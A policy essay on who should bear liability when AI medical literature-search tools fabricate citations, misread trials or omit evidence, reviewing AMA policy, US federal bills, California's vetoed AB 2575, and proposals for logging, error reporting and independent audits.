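Suppose the tool makes one of three errors about the man on dialysis: it cites a nonexistent trial, misreads a real trial that excluded dialysis patients, or cites two sound trials but omits a third that found more bleeding. A fair division of responsibility should take into account who could have prevented the error most easily, who knew of the risk, and who benefits from the tool.

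Clicking on a citation will often reveal that it is fabricated, so a physician who prescribes a dangerous drug without checking deserves some of the blame. But the software's maker can prevent the error with far less effort. If clinicians had spent one minute checking each answer OpenEvidence gave in June 2026, they would have spent more than 460,000 hours that month. Software that copies references from a database prevents most fabrications without taking any of the clinician's time. Holding only clinicians responsible would excuse a maker that omitted this safeguard.

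Responsibility for the misread trial should depend on what the physician could read. If the abstract states that the trial excluded dialysis patients, a physician who knows the patient can spot the mismatch in about a minute. If the exclusion appears only in a paywalled full text that the maker has licensed, the tool had access to it but the physician did not. The maker can also measure how often its tool applies trials to the wrong patients, which no single user can do.

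Nothing in the answer reveals the missing trial, so the physician would have to repeat the search elsewhere to find it, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. But the maker knows which journals its collection lacks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Clinical Evidence Summarization Needs to Ensure Trustworthiness*, give the example of a model that must summarise ten studies when copyright leaves only eight available, and fills the gap with speculation. A maker can't include a journal whose publisher refuses a licence, but it can warn clinicians about the gap. If the maker gave a clear warning and the physician searched elsewhere without success, perhaps nobody was careless, and only a no-fault fund would compensate the patient.

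A hospital's responsibility should depend on what reasonable testing would have found. A modest test would probably reveal that a tool often fabricates references, but it could easily fail to detect that a tool left out one trial.

| Error | What would reveal it | Cheapest prevention | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Usually one click | The maker's automatic check | Mainly the maker, with a share for a clinician who never looked |
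| Real paper misread | The abstract, or sometimes only the full text | The maker's comparison of patient and trial, or the clinician's reading if the text is open | Both, in proportion to what each could see |
| Relevant trial left out | A separate search | A wider collection, better ranking or a specific warning from the maker | The maker, or a fund if nobody was careless |

Considering who benefits from the tool is less helpful for dividing responsibility, because the same parties benefit regardless of the error. The maker earns money, the clinician saves time, the hospital may get more work done, and patients benefit when the tool's answer is right. This is a good argument against holding the clinician solely responsible, but it does not determine how much responsibility each party should bear.

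### Does human review protect the patient or the maker?

Lawton and colleagues describe a clinician as a "liability sink" when the clinician absorbs the blame for a system's recommendation without any real control over how the system produced it. They compare this role to that of a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. They also compare it to the position of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions switched off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to act. Lawton runs clinical AI at a British hospital group and lists being a potential liability sink himself in the article's declaration of interests.

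The usual argument for holding clinicians responsible is that only they know the patient. In *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, Armitage (2025) makes a strong case that doctors should answer for an AI-written note they approve as they would for any other note, because they were present at the visit and can compare the note with what happened. Armitage limits the argument to clinical documentation, and it applies only in part to literature search. A physician knows whether a patient on dialysis has bled before or forgets his tablets, but was not present at the trial and has usually not read the paper.

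Responsibility should probably be divided by subject. The physician should answer for describing the patient correctly and for judging whether the reported evidence applies to that patient. If the patient is on dialysis and the physician leaves that out of the query, the tool's maker has a good defence. The maker should answer for reporting the evidence accurately and for disclosing what the tool's search could not cover.

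*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on medical ethics, argues that it matters who is legally at fault, though some people think it hardly does because the employer normally pays. According to the article, a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even when someone else pays, and software companies that never pay for a system's errors have little financial reason to improve it beyond what sells. Licensing bodies can remove a careless doctor from practice, but the article finds no comparable mechanism for software companies.

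Lawton and colleagues would rather redesign the tools so that clinicians have real control. Their preferred systems give clinicians and patients information to discuss, such as the likely results of each treatment, possibly without recommending one. They are more comfortable with clinicians accepting liability for decisions made this way, but would still apply a reformed product liability law to defective information. A literature search tool could follow this design by setting out each trial's patients and results side by side. That would help with the misread trial but not with the omitted third trial, because the table would still look complete without it.

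### What the AMA now proposes

The AMA's rules on liability date from 2019 and 2024. The strictest requires developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to accept liability for system failures and carry suitable insurance. This rule doesn't seem to cover literature search tools, which normally leave the decision to a clinician. But in a passage on misinformation in its 2024 policy, the AMA applies the same requirement to developers of AI systems and the content their tools generate. The AMA therefore seems to want developers to be liable for misleading summaries too, though it doesn't explain what happens if the physician could easily have checked the summary.

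The policies also oppose agreements that stop users from discussing flaws or patient harm. Under them, insurers should not pay for tools with such "gag clauses", and whoever imposes or enforces one should be liable for any harm. UpToDate's ban on disclosing its AI output might count as a gag clause if the company used it to suppress a report of a dangerous answer.

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a fuller framework. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that it covers decisions and actions as well as failures. The framework also opposes vendor indemnification clauses, which would help clinicians who use free tools with such terms, but only if legislators adopted that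 position.

### Bills that would shift liability

American legislators have proposed moving liability in opposite directions. The table covers two federal bills, a federal discussion draft and a California bill.

| Proposal | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Protects makers from claims when a professional used the tool, on conditions | In committee in June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Applies product liability to makers of AI systems | In committee in June 2026 |
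| Trump America AI Act draft, March 2026 | Gives makers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft |
| California AB 2575, 2026 | Stops makers and hospitals from escaping liability because a clinician failed to override the tool | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |

Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). To gain immunity under the bill, a maker would have to publish a technical description of its product and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations and failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

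The RISE Act would cover all three errors in the dialysis case, because it defines "error" to include fabricated, misleading and incomplete output and material omissions that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A maker that met the Act's conditions would therefore be immune even for the missing trial, which the physician was least able to detect. Disclosure would help hospitals choose tools, but a general statement about gaps has the same weakness as today's blanket warnings, so it is a poor reason to excuse the maker.

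The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI makers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, those who deploy a system would take on a maker's liability if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The National Law Review reports that deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the maker was available and solvent. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could threaten the $100 limits in some tools' terms of use. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as in committee.

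This approach fits the missing trial much better than the RISE Act does. It fits the misread trial less well if hospitals could leave the case too easily, because a hospital may have ignored repeated reports of the same mistake. According to Baker Donelson, the draft Trump America AI Act would impose joint and several liability for some shared failures. Under that rule, a patient can collect the full sum from either party, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. It would cover makers, as well as deployers that had substantially modified or misused a system, so a hospital that used the tool as supplied might not be covered.

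The company that sells a tool may not have built its underlying language model. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes the Character Technologies case, in which the judge also allowed product liability claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The tool company would normally be responsible for a journal missing from its search, but the model's supplier could share responsibility if the model invents references despite good retrieval.

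California came closest to changing the law when its legislature passed AB 2575 (CalMatters bill history). The bill would have barred a defendant that developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision support system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system cut off the defendant's own liability. The defendant could still have disputed causation and asked the jury to assign part of the fault to the clinician, according to a California Legislature analysis.

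Suppose a jury values an injury at $500,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the maker and 40% on the physician. The maker would owe $300,000, but it would owe nothing if the court accepted that the physician's failure to check cut off the maker's liability. The bill would have removed that all-or-nothing defence and let the jury divide the fault, which suits both the fabricated citation and the misread clinical trial.

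*Health care services* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists nurses' and other unions as supporters of the bill, and the California Medical Association, hospitals and businesses as opponents. The doctors' opposition seems at odds with the AMA's policy, possibly because many doctors own practices that select AI tools and the bill also restricted how employers could discipline staff who overrode one. A hospital association spokesman told Capitol Weekly that clinicians who harmed patients by overriding a tool would escape remedial action. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that they would still have to meet the standard of care.

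Governor Gavin Newsom objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. His veto message did not discuss the liability provision, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out, so a narrower bill might fare better. Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment, but it does not specify who pays when that judgment rests on a defective summary. Other states had made little progress by mid-2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found many bills on harm from AI tools, but none had passed that year.

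### Would liability slow useful tools?

Supporters of limits on liability argue that legal risk will keep good tools away from patients. According to the RISE Act's findings, unclear liability is holding back AI in professional work. The California coalition warned that AB 2575 would make hospitals reconsider useful systems, and that those serving poor communities would be hurt most. The concern is reasonable, since OpenEvidence left Europe over regulatory uncertainty. A maker facing large claims might also refuse questions about risky drugs, which are among those clinicians most need answered.

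In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin's reply to the industry is to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". The Senate Judiciary Committee says the AI LEAD Act doesn't prescribe particular development steps, so makers could choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. Insurance can also spread the cost. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and that the state is considering shared liability.

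Whether a search tool could afford liability depends on how often it causes harm, which nobody has measured. At OpenEvidence's June volume, paying for one $500,000 injury a month would cost about 1.8 cents per question. If the company showed one advertisement per question at Sacra's estimated prices, four to eight such injuries a month would use up the revenue. A tool that harmed fewer patients could pay fairly easily. The threat of liability would slow a tool that harmed many more, but that would be justified.

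### Records, reports and corrections

Any division of responsibility depends on being able to find out what went wrong. A maker should keep the question as typed, the searches it ran, the passages it sent to the model, the answer as displayed, and the versions of the model and document collection. For the missing trial, such a log would distinguish four causes:

- The physician left dialysis out of the question.
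- The collection did not contain the trial.
- The collection contained it, but the software ranked it too low.
- The model received the relevant passage and did not use it.

Only the first suggests that the physician is responsible. The tool's maker should keep these logs at least until the deadline for a lawsuit, and strictly limit access because they may contain patient details. AMA policy already calls for clinicians to record in the patient's notes any AI use that directly affects care. A short entry with an answer number would be enough to link the notes to the maker's log.

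Error reports should include mistakes that did not injure anyone. A 2026 bill in the Iowa Legislature is a useful model because its definition of a reportable event covers material near misses and malfunctions affecting clinical output. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose given by an AI tool, the tool's maker should hear about it before another physician receives the same answer. A public register would also let hospitals see whether others had reported the problem.

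To correct a mistake, the maker would have to search its logs for every answer that used the faulty passage and notify the clinicians who received those answers. OpenEvidence verifies its users, so it should be able to contact them. Serious errors need correction within hours or days, so the 30 days that the RISE Act allows for updating documents would be too long.

Independent testers should measure the three errors separately. Researchers already have methods for the first two. To test for missing trials, testers could give the tool the question from a new systematic review and see which of the review's trials it retrieved. If the review included 12 trials and the tool found 9, its recall would be 75%, and the testers could then check whether the other three changed the conclusion.

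Makers of AI literature search tools should not evaluate their own products. The AMA already holds that independent third parties should judge claims that an algorithm is explainable, according to its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry reports that the association wants the AI tools insurers use to review care audited at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. Literature search tools need the same audit schedule, because an annual audit alone could describe a version that clinicians had stopped using months earlier.
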